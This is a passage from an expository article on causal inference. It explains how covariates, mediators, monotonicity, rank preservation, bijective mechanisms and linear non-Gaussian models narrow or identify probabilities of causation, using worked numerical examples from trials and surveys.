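| 1 | 67 | 5 of 55 (0.09) | 10 of 12 (0.83) | 0.09 |
| 2 | 96 | 17 of 74 (0.23) | 13 of 22 (0.59) | 0.23 |
| 3 | 29 | 9 of 15 (0.60) | 2 of 14 (0.14) | 0.14 |

The lower bound is 0 at every stage because patients with a high level died less often. Weighting the upper bounds by the number of patients at each stage gives an overall upper bound of 0.168, compared with 0.237 without stratifying. The whole improvement comes from stage 3, where few patients with a low level survived. The bounds on the PN narrow from 0–1 to 0–0.778.

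As in a trial, the interval within a stratum is narrow when one of the recovery rates is close to 0 or 1. Covariates that predict the outcome well narrow the interval by pushing the rates toward 0 or 1, while irrelevant covariates leave it unchanged.

The covariates must not be effects of the treatment. Kuroki and Cai also allow variables on the path from treatment to outcome, which causes a problem if, for example, the treatment changes a patient's weight. The treated arm of a trial gives the recovery rate under treatment for patients grouped by their weight under treatment, but the bound requires that rate for people grouped by their weight under whichever treatment they choose.

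Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, extended the approach to treatments and outcomes with any finite number of values. Researchers need to know only that the covariates are not effects of the treatment, and can leave the rest of the diagram unspecified. They also don't need to measure all the covariates together. If one study records age and another records sex, each adds equations to a single linear program. Xie and Li proved that the resulting bounds are valid.

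### Narrowing the interval with mediators

Suppose the drug in our trial works only by reducing inflammation, and the diagram has no unobserved common causes. Inflammation is low in 90% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones. Patients with low inflammation recover 65% of the time, and those with high inflammation 15% of the time. These figures match the trial's recovery rates of 0.6 with treatment and 0.3 without.

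Let a be the share of patients whose inflammation is low only with the drug, and b the share who recover only if their inflammation is low. The drug helps patients who have both properties. It also helps anyone whose inflammation is low only *without* the drug and who recovers only if it is *high*. Subtracting the average effects gives a − 0.6 and b − 0.5 for these two shares, so

PNS = ab + (a − 0.6)(b − 0.5).

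This is a small polynomial program. The data limit a to between 0.6 and 0.7 and b to between 0.5 and 0.65, so the PNS lies between 0.3 and 0.47. The lower bound stays at 0.3, but the upper bound falls from 0.6 because at least 20% of patients have low inflammation with or without the drug, and the drug can't help them.

*General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2027) derives upper bounds of this kind for treatments and outcomes with several values, including cases where the treatment also has a direct effect. Xie and Li instead add the mediator to their program, so it contains products of unknowns.

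These gains depend on a stronger assumption than the gains from covariates. When the treatment also affects the outcome directly, both papers assume that a patient's outcome under one treatment is independent of what the mediator would have been under another, given the mediator's value under the first. This is a form of cross-world independence, so researchers who reject such assumptions for natural direct effects can't consistently rely on this one.

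### Several treatment levels and continuous outcomes

The linear program grows quickly when treatment and outcome have more than two values. With n values each, there are n^n response types and n possible choices of treatment, so the program has 81 unknowns for n = 3 and 15,625 for n = 5. Earlier work found formulas that avoid the program and proved that their bounds are valid, but it checked sharpness only numerically, and only for three and four values. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that these bounds are sharp for any number of values, except for some queries that repeat an outcome. They gave a corrected formula for those queries that also covers all the others.

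An example shows where one of the new bounds comes from. Equal numbers of people choose no drug, a low dose and a high dose. In trials, the recovery rates for these options are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. Among the people who choose each option, the rates are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The query is the share of all people who would recover on the high dose but not on the low dose or without the drug.

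The share can't exceed 0.6, the recovery rate on the high dose. For a tighter limit, we take each option in turn and count the people with this pattern who did not choose it. At most 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 of the population did not choose the high dose but would recover on it. At most 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 did not choose the low dose and would not recover on it. For no drug, the figure is about 0.7 − 0.233 = 0.467. Each person with the pattern chose one option and so appears in two of the three counts. Twice the share is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.467 = 1.167, so the share is at most 0.583. Shu and Li's theorem guarantees that some model reaches this limit.

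Covariates can matter even more here than in the binary case, although real ones will rarely be as informative as in the following example. Shu and colleagues constructed data on 900 people who take a diabetes drug regularly, occasionally or never. The query is the share who would stay healthy with regular use, develop prediabetes with occasional use and develop diabetes with none. After adjustment for family history, each outcome would occur in more than half of people if everyone used the drug at the corresponding level. The bounds on the query are 0 to 0.551. Dividing people by family history lowers the upper bound to 0.033, because in each group one of the three outcomes occurs in only one person in 30.

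*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (Chaoge, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the PN with two thresholds, as the share of people who would have scored below c_0 without treatment among treated people who score at least c_1. The paper proves sharp bounds on this share when treatment is as good as random within groups that share the same covariates.

Suppose 60% of treated patients score at least 70, while 30% of untreated patients score at least 50 and 10% score at least 70. Among treated patients who scored at least 70, the share who would have scored below 50 without treatment lies between 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and 1. If treatment never lowers anyone's score, the upper bound falls to 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83.

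Chaoge and colleagues also derive sharp bounds for researchers who can limit how strongly the two potential outcomes depend on each other. They describe the dependence with a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of at least zero, the interval in this example is 0.5 to 0.7. It is often plausible that people who do well with treatment would also do relatively well without it, but researchers can't confirm this or the choice of copula from the trial.

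### Width that more data can remove

An interval for the PNS shrinks to a point if every stratum has a recovery rate of exactly 0 or 1 in at least one condition, or if we assume that treatment harms no one. *Identification and Estimation of "Causes of Effects" using Covariate-Mediator Information* (Shingaki and Kuroki, 2024) proposes conditions under which covariates and a mediator together identify such quantities.

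A larger sample locates the endpoints of the interval more precisely but doesn't shrink the interval in this way. With 1,000 people in each arm of the trial and 1,000 in survey A, the 95% margin of error is about 0.04 for the lower bound of 0.35 and 0.05 for the upper bound of 0.55. With 100 times as many people, the margins fall to 0.004 and 0.005, but the distance between the bounds is still 0.2.

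Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, show how to calculate these margins and the sample sizes needed for a chosen precision. The estimated bound is approximately normal in large samples if one of the limits clearly determines it. If two limits tie, the estimate is not approximately normal and the standard bootstrap (resampling the data to estimate the error) fails. Cheng and colleagues' simulation method works in both cases.

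Near-ties also make the estimated interval too narrow on average. The lower bound is the largest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high, and the upper bound is the smallest of several, which tends to be too low. Deja avoids this by using one part of the sample to choose which limits to use and another part to estimate them. In simulations, its confidence intervals were wider than those from the usual method and covered each endpoint in 93% to 100% of cases, compared with 78.5% to 100%.

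Dividing the data into more strata makes both problems worse. The breast cancer result depends on 14 stage 3 patients with a low receptor level, of whom two survived. If four had survived, the upper bound would have been 0.19 instead of 0.168. Deja cites a simulation with 15 binary covariates in which most of the 32,768 strata were too small to use, even with five million people in each of two samples. Researchers therefore have to merge strata, which can widen the true interval. In principle they can avoid this, because Deja proved that 16 well-chosen strata are always enough to match the PNS bounds from the full set of covariates, but those strata are hard to find from a limited sample.

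## Assuming that responses are monotone

The interval for the PNS shrinks to a point if treatment harms no one, an assumption called monotonicity. Epidemiologists call it "no prevention" because they usually study a harmful exposure and a disease, and they assume that the exposure never prevents the disease in anyone.

Let x stand for treatment, x' for no treatment and y for recovery. If treatment harms no one, everyone who would recover without it would also recover with it. The only other people who recover with treatment are those it helps, so

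PNS = P(y_x) − P(y_x').

For the PN, we compare two recovery rates. P(y), the rate when people choose for themselves, counts takers who recover with treatment and non-takers who recover without it. P(y_x') counts takers and non-takers who would recover without it. Non-takers contribute equally to both, so the difference is the share of people who took the treatment and recovered only because of it. Dividing by the share who took it and recovered gives

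PN = [P(y) − P(y_x')] / P(x, y).

In survey B, 50% of people recover overall, and 40% take the treatment and recover. The PNS is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and the PN is (0.5 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.5. Without monotonicity, the same data allow a PNS of up to 0.5 and a PN of up to 0.75.

Tian and Pearl compare this PN with the excess risk ratio, 1 − 1/RR, which epidemiologists often treat as the share of cases due to an exposure. The relative risk in survey B is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the excess risk ratio is 0.75. This equals the PN only if treatment harms no one and there is no confounding. Correcting for confounding adds [P(y | x') − P(y_x')]/P(x, y), which here is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.4 = −0.25, and gives a PN of 0.5. If the outcome were an injury, a court that relied on the survey's relative risk would put the probability of causation well above the "more likely than not" threshold of 0.5, while the corrected probability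 equals that threshold.

With survey B alone, assuming monotonicity doesn't narrow the range for the PNS at all. Under the same assumption, the trial alone gives the PNS, but we need both sources to find the PN for people who choose their own treatment.

Monotonicity also determines the PN within each group of patients, as Deja notes. Suppose half the patients in our trial are old and recover at a rate of 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without, while the young recover at 0.7 and 0.2. Among treated patients in the trial who recovered, the PN is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2 for the old and 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71, for the young. The PN for the whole trial is 0.5, which describes neither group well.

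### A check that monotonicity can fail

If treatment harms no one, treating everybody can't lower the recovery rate below what it is when people choose, and treating nobody can't raise it above that. Therefore

P(y_x') ≤ P(y) ≤ P(y_x).

In survey A, 65% of people recover, which is more than the 60% who would recover if everyone were treated, so monotonicity fails. Monotonicity would also require a PNS of 0.3, but the trial and survey A together imply a PNS of at least 0.35. Non-takers recover at a rate of 0.4 but would recover at a rate of 0.3 if treated, so treatment would harm at least 10% of them, or 5% of the population.

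Tian and Pearl suggest that a researcher with overwhelming reasons to believe the treatment is harmless could instead use the inequalities to test whether the trial and the survey drew on the same population.

Survey B passes the check, since 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.6. Tian and Pearl showed that for any data that pass, some monotone model fits. But the trial and survey B also fit a non-monotone model, in which the treatment helps 60% of takers and harms 20%, and would help 40% of non-takers and harm 20%. In that model, the treatment harms or would harm a fifth of the population, and the PNS is 0.5.

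The check misses this harm because it only compares averages. The left inequality holds whenever the average effect on takers isn't negative, and the right one holds whenever the average effect on non-takers isn't negative. Researchers can repeat the comparison within age or sex groups, and a negative average effect in any group would refute monotonicity. Harm can still go unnoticed in a group where more people benefit than are harmed.

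### Keeping the same rank

For outcomes on a continuous scale, knowing that treatment never lowers anyone's outcome isn't generally enough to determine the PN exactly. In the earlier example with score thresholds of 50 and 70, this assumption narrowed the PN's range only from 0.5–1 to 0.5–0.83. Chaoge and colleagues show that the assumption gives an exact value when the two thresholds are equal, because the score can then be treated as a binary outcome. When the thresholds differ, the PN also depends on how much treatment changes each patient's score, which the assumption doesn't determine.

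A stronger assumption is that the noise is a single number U, representing everything besides treatment that affects a patient's outcome, and that a higher U means a higher outcome both with and without treatment. Let F_0 and F_1 be the cumulative distributions of the untreated and treated outcomes in a randomised trial, so F_0(y) is the share of untreated patients with an outcome of y or less.

Consider an untreated patient with noise u and outcome y. The people whose untreated outcome would be no higher than hers are exactly those with U ≤ u. They are also the people whose treated outcome would be no higher than hers. She therefore has the same rank in both distributions, and her treated outcome would have been

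y* = F_1⁻¹(F_0(y)).

For example, suppose outcomes are spread uniformly between 0 and 10 without treatment and between 5 and 25 with it. An untreated patient with an outcome of 4 is at the 40th percentile. The 40th percentile of treated outcomes is 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 13, so her outcome with treatment would have been 13.

Suppose instead that the noise acts in the opposite direction under treatment, perhaps because a strong immune system protects untreated patients but causes a reaction to the drug. The patient at the 40th percentile without treatment would then be at the 60th with it, and her outcome would have been 17. The trial would still produce the same two distributions. Any two continuous distributions can be linked by a rule that preserves ranks or by one that reverses them, so data on treatment and outcome alone can't show which rule is right.

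Assuming that treatment preserves patients' ranks is different from assuming that it harms no one. If treated outcomes ranged from 4 to 6, a patient whose outcome would be 9 without treatment would keep her rank but fall to 5.8. Treatment could also reverse the patients' ranking without harming anyone, if treated outcomes ranged from 10 to 30.

With a binary outcome, monotonicity and rank preservation coincide whenever treatment helps on average. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding*, describe rank preservation as the coupling in which P(Y_1 ≤ a, Y_0 ≤ b) is as large as the separate distributions of Y_1 and Y_0 allow, which is the smaller of P(Y_1 ≤ a) and P(Y_0 ≤ b). In our trial this makes the share who never recover min(0.4, 0.7) = 0.4. That is everyone who would not recover with treatment, so treatment harms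 nobody.

Sun and Zhang also distinguish between keeping one's rank in the whole population and keeping it among people with the same covariates. Suppose half the patients are old, with untreated outcomes from 0 to 5, and half are young, with untreated outcomes from 5 to 10. Treated outcomes range from 15 to 25 for the old and from 5 to 15 for the young, and outcomes are uniformly distributed within each range. The overall distributions are the same as before. An old patient with an untreated outcome of 4 is at the 80th percentile for her age, so she would have had 23 with treatment if she kept that rank, compared with 13 if she kept her rank in the whole population.

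If ranks stay the same in the whole population, they also stay the same within each group. So if the two calculations disagree, as they do here, the assumption about the whole population is false, though the assumption about groups may still be true.

### One-to-one mechanisms

Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, extend this reasoning to treatments with any number of values and to any variable in a causal diagram. They call a mechanism bijective if, for each setting of the variable's parents, different noise values produce different outcomes. If we know the function, we can then work out the noise from the parents and the outcome.

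Their first theorem concerns a single-valued outcome whose noise is independent of its parents. If the outcome strictly increases with the noise at every setting of the parents, or strictly decreases at every setting, observational data determine all counterfactuals for that outcome. Lu and co-authors had proved a version of this in 2020.

The outcome must be monotone in the noise in the same direction at every treatment value. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, give an example with two models in which the noise U is uniform between 0 and 1. The treated outcome is U in both models. The untreated outcome is U − 1 in the first and −U in the second, and both of these are uniform between −1 and 0. For an untreated unit with outcome −0.3, the treated outcome would have been 0.7 in the first model and 0.3 in the second. In both models the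 outcome is strictly monotone in U at each treatment value, but in the second it increases with U under treatment and decreases with U otherwise.

Reversing the noise at every treatment value would not change the counterfactuals. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two bijective mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when we can turn one into the other by relabelling the noise the same way at every treatment value. We therefore don't need to know the true scale or direction of the noise.

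Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman's example is meant for researchers who train neural networks to reproduce observed data and then use them to compute counterfactuals. A perfect fit doesn't show that the counterfactuals are correct if another network fits equally well but gives different ones. They propose estimating how much the counterfactual predictions of equally well-fitting networks can differ, and reporting this as a worst-case error.

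Several familiar models satisfy the one-direction condition automatically. In the table, y is the outcome observed under treatment x, and the last column gives the outcome the same unit would have had under x'.

| Model | Equation | Outcome under x' |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | Y = g(x) + U | y + g(x') − g(x) |
| Location-scale | Y = l(x) + s(x)U, with s(x) > 0 | l(x') + [s(x')/s(x)] × (y − l(x)) |
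| Post-nonlinear | Y = h(g(x) + U), with h strictly monotone | h(h⁻¹(y) + g(x') − g(x)) |

An additive-noise model shifts every outcome by the same amount, so it can't describe our uniform example, in which treatment doubles the spread. A location-scale model can, with l = 0 and s = 1 for untreated patients and l = 5 and s = 2 for treated ones. It turns an untreated outcome of 4 into 5 + 2 × 4 = 13. A post-nonlinear model also fits. If we add 5 to every outcome, treatment doubles the result, so the treated outcome is again 2 × (4 + 5) − 5 = 13. The two models agree because all increasing models that fit the same two distributions preserve ranks. To get 17, a location-scale model would need l = 25 and s = −2 for treated patients, but s must be positive.

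Additive noise implies that the outcome distributions in the two arms of a trial have the same shape, so trial data can refute it. But matching shapes don't confirm it, because symmetric noise could change sign with treatment without changing the distribution in either arm. The same is true of linear equations with additive noise, which are a special case.

### When people choose their own treatment

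In a survey, if people with high U tend to choose treatment, an untreated person's rank among the untreated overstates her rank in the population. With a trial, we can find her population rank by looking up her outcome in the trial's untreated distribution instead. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove two further theorems that apply when there is no trial of the treatment itself.

The first uses an instrument, a variable that affects treatment but is independent of the noise and has no other route to the outcome. A random offer of treatment is an example. Treatment and instrument have finitely many values, and the outcome must still change with the noise in one direction. The main additional requirements are:

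- Every treatment value occurs at every noise level.
- The instrument has at least as many values as the treatment and strongly affects the choice of treatment at every noise level.

For a binary treatment and a binary offer, the second requirement means that the offer changes the probability of taking the treatment by at least some fixed amount at every value of U, so it fails if some kinds of people ignore the offer. The requirement is demanding, and nobody can check it directly because U is unobserved. The theorem also requires the functions and distributions to be smooth.

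The second theorem uses a variable Z that satisfies the backdoor criterion, meaning that treatment and noise are independent among people with the same Z. The theorem allows outcomes with several dimensions. Instead of assuming that the outcome increases with the noise, it requires a continuous treatment and a mechanism that changes smoothly with it. For a one-dimensional outcome, this has much the same effect as the one-direction condition, because a mechanism can't change smoothly from increasing to decreasing without ceasing to be one-to-one. Z must also affect the noise strongly. For a one-dimensional outcome, this means that at each noise level, there must be two values of Z for which the density of the noise rises or falls at different proportional rates.

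Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested their methods on simulated video streaming. A video player chooses a quality level for every few seconds of video, and the question is how fast the download would have been at a different quality. The noise is the capacity of the network link. There is a physical reason to assume that the response is monotone in the noise, since more capacity means faster downloads at any quality. Because the player responds to network conditions, capacity affects both the chosen quality and the download speed.

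The simulator supplies the true counterfactuals. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the error of a standard simulator, which assumes that the chosen quality has no effect on speed.

| Training data | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Quality chosen at random | 4.1% |
| Instrument: sessions randomly assigned to ten selection algorithms | 10.0% |
| Backdoor: algorithms that look only at the player's buffer | 10.4% |
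| Instrument and backdoor together | 6.4% |

Randomising the treatment itself worked best. The other methods still removed roughly 90% or more of the standard simulator's error, although the neural networks didn't meet all of the theorems' smoothness conditions.

### Testing whether people keep their ranks

Economists have studied rank preservation for decades because they want to know who gains from a policy. A job training programme might raise the 25th percentile of earnings by $500, but a person at the 25th percentile gains that amount only if people keep their ranks.

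Dong and Shen (2015) distinguish two versions of the assumption in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*. Rank invariance means that each person has the same rank with and without treatment. Rank similarity allows for luck, and requires only that each person's rank has the same probability distribution in both cases. They illustrate the difference with a student and her clone who take the same test. The two will rarely get exactly the same score, but if they took the test many times, their ranks would have the same distribution.

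The formula for y* requires rank invariance. Under rank similarity, a patient at the 40th percentile without treatment might have ranked somewhat higher or lower with it, so we can't compute her treated outcome. If we know how likely she is to be at each rank, we can still find her expected gain by taking the difference between the treated and untreated quantiles at each rank and averaging these differences, weighted by those probabilities.

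Both versions imply that ranks have the same distribution with and without treatment among people with the same observed characteristics, which researchers can test. In our example of old and young patients, the old are in the lower half of the ranking without treatment and the upper half with it, so ranks can't have stayed the same. *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables* (2025) connects the assumption to stochastic dominance. If one group is more likely than another to exceed every threshold without treatment, the same must hold with treatment.

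Dong and Shen applied their test to an experiment with 5,102 men and 6,102 women under the US Job Training Partnership Act. A lottery decided who was offered training. Because not everyone accepted, Dong and Shen used the offer as an instrument and studied the people who would train only if offered a place. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months. The characteristics included age, education, ethnicity, marital status and recent employment.

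The test rejected rank similarity for both sexes, with p-values below 0.001. The violations were mainly at the lower end of the earnings distribution for women and at almost every level for men. As a control, Dong and Shen repeated the test with age, which training can't change, as the outcome and found no violation.

Training had little measurable effect on the lower part of men's earnings distribution. At the 25th percentile, the estimated gain was $489, with a standard error of $747. But since men changed places in the ranking, some of the poorest men may have gained from training and others lost. The small estimate therefore doesn't show that training did nothing for them.

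In *Testing Rank Similarity* (2018), Frandsen and Lefgren developed a related regression-based test and applied it to Tennessee's STAR experiment, which assigned schoolchildren to smaller classes. They found that systematic changes in rank can be large enough to matter in practice.

These tests have no power if the covariates don't predict outcomes. Tests that compare only average ranks can also miss changes in one part of the distribution. In one of Dong and Shen's simulations with 1,000 people, a test that compared the distribution at seven points detected the violation 91% of the time, while a test of average ranks detected it 21% of the time.

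More importantly, no test of this kind can detect changes of rank among people with the same observed characteristics. Suppose that treated outcomes range from 5 to 15 for old patients and from 15 to 25 for young ones. Each group then occupies the same half of the ranking in both arms, so the test detects no change. But treatment could still reverse the order within each group. An old patient with an untreated outcome of 4 would then have had an outcome of 7 with treatment, rather than the 13 expected if ranks were preserved.

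*Noncompliance in randomized control trials without exclusion restrictions* (2019) points out that both tests concern ranks in the whole population, so a rejection doesn't refute rank similarity among people with the same covariates. If age explains why ranks changed, researchers can instead assume rank similarity among people of the same age. They need another characteristic to test that assumption, and they have none left once they have conditioned on everything they measured.

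### When the diagram is uncertain

So far we have assumed that we know which variables affect which. In *CAFE*, Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) study prediction without that knowledge. They assume that all variables are observed, that the diagram has no loops, and that each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. Under some technical conditions, the observational distribution and a diagram that fits it then determine each unit's counterfactual outcome. To update the noise, we subtract the predicted value from the observed one, which gives the noise exactly.

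Sometimes several diagrams fit the same distribution. Han and colleagues construct an example with a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X, all normally distributed with variance 1 and pairwise correlations of 1/2. Any of the six orderings of the variables can produce this distribution. One counterfactual question is what Y would have been for a unit with T = 1 and Y = 1 if T had been −1.

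| Orderings | Y if T had been −1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Y comes before T (three orderings) | 1 | 1/2 |
| T comes first (two orderings) | 0 | 1/3 |
| X, then T, then Y | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The prediction is a distribution over three values, and its mean, about 0.56, isn't the right answer under any of the orderings. The weights come from treating all six orderings as equally likely beforehand, and more observational data wouldn't change them. An experiment on T would help, because the average effect of T on Y differs between the three rows.

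Computing such a distribution exactly is rarely feasible because the number of possible diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Han and colleagues instead trained a neural network, CAFE, on artificial datasets from random additive-noise models whose true counterfactuals they knew. Given a new dataset, a unit and an intervention, the network outputs a distribution for the unit's outcome. In the example with six orderings, its error in predicting the mean fell from 0.46 with 50 observations to 0.09 with 1,000.

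CAFE had the lowest error of the eight methods on six of seven synthetic datasets in which the observational distribution determines the diagram. But on one dataset its typical error was 1.20, compared with 1.37 for predicting that the outcome wouldn't change. The exact distribution would have determined the answer, but 2,000 observations weren't enough to estimate it accurately.

CAFE also did well on a simulated production line with unobserved variables and noise that isn't additive. The task was to predict whether a part would have passed inspection if a machine had pressed it with a different force. In the version with one product, CAFE was right 98% of the time at the lower of two forces and 100% of the time at the higher. Predicting no change was right 93% of the time at the lower force and 12% at the higher.

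The predicted distributions include uncertainty about the diagram and, with limited data, about the functions. They don't include uncertainty about whether noise is additive, because every model in CAFE's training data had additive noise. If only one diagram fits, the ideal prediction narrows to a single value as the data grow, even if that value is wrong because the noise changes sign with treatment.

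## Assuming linear equations, with Gaussian or non-Gaussian noise

In linear models, the simplest additive-noise models, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise, and the weights (coefficients) are the same for every unit. Under this assumption, experimental and observational data together determine every counterfactual, even if the variables share unobserved causes.

Suppose a drug dose X affects a hormone level Z, and both affect a health score Y:

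Z = 2X + U_Z

Y = 3Z − X + U_Y

One patient has x = 1, z = 3 and y = 9. Her noise values are u_Z = 3 − 2 = 1 and u_Y = 9 − 9 + 1 = 1. If her dose had been 0, her hormone level would have been 1 and her score 3 × 1 − 0 + 1 = 4.

### Why experiments and observation are enough

We could do this calculation because we knew the equations. For any linear model without feedback loops, we can find them as follows:

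1. To find the coefficient of X in the equation for Y, we fix every variable except Y and then raise X by one unit. Every patient's score changes by exactly the coefficient. A change of zero means that the diagram has no arrow from X to Y, so we don't need to know the diagram in advance.
2. With the coefficients in hand, we return to the observational data and compute each patient's noise by subtraction, for example u_Y = y − 3z + x. Across the population, these residuals give the joint distribution of all the noise variables.
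3. The coefficients and the joint noise distribution make up a complete structural causal model, from which we can compute any counterfactual.

Two linear models that agree on all observational and interventional distributions must therefore agree on every counterfactual. The proof doesn't require the noise variables to be independent or to have any particular distribution. For example, if healthier people choose higher doses, U_X and U_Y are dependent, and we can learn the form of that dependence from the residuals.

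One experiment per variable is enough to find the direct coefficients. Raising only the dose by one unit raises the hormone level by 2 and the score by 5, and raising only the hormone level by one unit raises the score by 3. The direct coefficient of the dose on the score is then 5 − 2 × 3 = −1.

Some questions need even less. Let τ be the total effect of X on Y, here 5. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear “Microscope” for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, gives a formula for the expected counterfactual outcome under any evidence e:

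E(Y_x | e) = E(Y | e) + τ(x − E(X | e)).

For our patient this is 9 + 5 × (0 − 1) = 4. If we knew only her score, we would first have to estimate her dose. With X, U_Z and U_Y independent and standard normal, the best estimate is 9/7, or about 1.29, and her expected score without the drug is about 2.6. The formula works even if we can't find the separate coefficients along the path through the hormone.

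Cai and Kuroki (2005), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Linear Structural Equation Models*, derive the variance as well, for models with Gaussian (normally distributed) noise. If everyone received the same dose, the variance of the score would be

Var(Y | X) + (τ − β)² Var(X),

where β is the slope when we regress the score on the dose in observational data. Suppose sicker patients take higher doses, so that β is 2 although τ is 5, and the dose has variance 1. In the observational data, differences in dose account for 2² = 4 of the variance in scores. With equal doses, that part disappears, but differences in health that the doses had been offsetting now contribute 3² = 9. Giving everyone the same dose would therefore make scores more unequal.

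### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Without experiments, assuming linear equations may leave even the direction of an effect undetermined. Suppose X and Y are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have correlation 0.6. The equation Y = 0.6X + noise fits the data, but so does X = 0.6Y + noise. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* that means and covariances describe a Gaussian distribution completely. Both equations give the same means and covariances here, so observational data can't distinguish them. An experiment that raises X by one unit can, because Y then rises by 0.6 on average under the first equation and doesn't change under the second.

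With non-Gaussian noise, we can often find the causal direction from observational data. Let X and U be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + U. The best-fitting line for predicting X from Y is X = 0.5Y, with residual X − 0.5Y. When Y = 2, X must be 1 and the residual is 0, but when Y = 0, the residual can be anything from −1 to 1. Because the residual's spread depends on Y, no linear equation from Y to X with independent noise fits the data.

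Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006), in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery*, extended this idea to any number of variables. Their model, LiNGAM, has three conditions:

- The equations are linear and the diagram has no loops.
- The noise variables are independent, as in any Markovian model.
- Each noise variable is continuous, varies between units and is not Gaussian.

Under these conditions the observational distribution determines the causal order and all the coefficients. The proof uses independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixtures into independent sources. It applies because every variable in a linear model is a mixture of noise variables. In our example, Z = 2U_X + U_Z and Y = 5U_X + 3U_Z + U_Y. ICA finds combinations of the observed variables that are independent of one another. If the noise is non-Gaussian, the only such combinations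 are the noise variables, in an arbitrary order and on arbitrary scales. With Gaussian noise, other combinations are independent too, so ICA can't identify the noise variables.

For our drug example, ICA might return the components in the first column below.

| Component | Whose noise it is | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 2X − 6Z + 2Y | Y | Y − 3Z + X |
| 5X | X | X |
| 2X − Z | Z | Z − 2X |

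We have to match each component to a variable it contains. The component 5X can only be the noise of X. That leaves Z for 2X − Z, and Y for the remaining component. Shimizu and colleagues proved that a model without loops has exactly one such matching. We then rescale each component so that its matched variable has coefficient 1, and read off the original equations.

In real samples, estimated coefficients are never exactly zero, so the algorithm has to look for the matching closest to the ideal pattern. ICA can also stop at a local optimum, so different starting points can give different answers. Schkoda, Robeva and Drton (2024), in *Causal Discovery of Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Unobserved Confounding*, add that the results can depend on the units of measurement. They describe a later method, DirectLiNGAM, that avoids ICA. It uses regressions and independence tests to find a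 variable with no observed causes, removes that variable's effects from the data, and repeats.

If the three conditions hold, researchers can compute every counterfactual without running an experiment. With Gaussian noise, they need experiments to find the causal order, but can then compute the same counterfactuals. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that for general nonlinear functions, non-Gaussian noise is not enough to find the order, and researchers need additional structure, such as time series.

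### Reversing the noise

We also can't use non-Gaussian noise to show that the counterfactuals are right. Earlier, we changed the sign of symmetric noise at some treatment values without changing the distribution of outcomes in any experiment. A similar construction works for noise with any continuous distribution.

Suppose the noise variables in our drug example are independent, and let F be the cumulative distribution of U_Y. We build a rival model with the same equations, except that when x = 0 it replaces U_Y with

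F⁻¹(1 − F(U_Y)).

This reverses the patients' ranks, so noise at the 90th percentile becomes noise at the 10th. Because F(U_Y) and 1 − F(U_Y) are both uniform between 0 and 1, the reversed noise has the same distribution F as the original.

In both models, the noise in the score has distribution F at every dose and hormone level, whether patients chose them or an experimenter set them. P(Y | x, z) is therefore the same in both, and so are the equations for X and Z. Both models are Markovian, so the product formula gives them the same results in every experiment.

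The models disagree about our patient, whose noise u_Y was 1. The linear model implies a score of 4 without the drug. The rival's answer depends on F:

| Distribution of U_Y | Reversed noise | Score if the dose had been 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −1 | 2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 0.46 | 3.46 |
| Uniform from 0 to 4 | 3 | 6 |

The problem remains for the last two distributions, which are non-Gaussian. ICA can't distinguish the models because their observational distributions are identical. Shimizu and colleagues recommend controlled experiments as the only way to verify a causal model, but the rival model would correctly predict the results of all of them.

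Only the assumption of linearity rules out the rival model, because it requires the drug to change everyone's score by the same amount. In the linear model, reducing the dose from 1 to 0 lowers every patient's score by 5 points. In the rival with uniform noise, it lowers the score by 3 points for a patient with u_Y = 1 and by 7 points for a patient with u_Y = 3. The average drop is still 5 points, and an experiment on the dose can measure only that average.

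### Coefficients that vary between people

Pearl calls this assumption "effect homogeneity" and warns that it may exclude populations whose subgroups respond very differently. If we drop the assumption but keep the linear form, the equation becomes Y = U + βX, where both U and β can differ between people.

With only two treatment values, this equation excludes nothing, because any pair of outcomes fits if U is the untreated outcome and β is the difference that treatment makes. In our trial, β is 1 for people whom treatment helps, −1 for those it harms and 0 for everyone else. The PNS is therefore the share of people with β = 1, and it can still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

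Testing more treatment values can help distinguish models that imply different counterfactuals. Let U be standard normal, and compare a model in which β = 1 for everyone with one in which β = 1 − 2U. At dose 1 the outcomes are 1 + U and 1 − U, which have the same distribution. A trial of doses 0 and 1 therefore can't distinguish the models, although a person with an outcome of 2 at dose 0 would have had 3 at dose 1 in the first model and −1 in the second. Adding dose 1/2 would distinguish them, because outcomes at that dose vary in the first model but equal 1/2 for everyone in the second.

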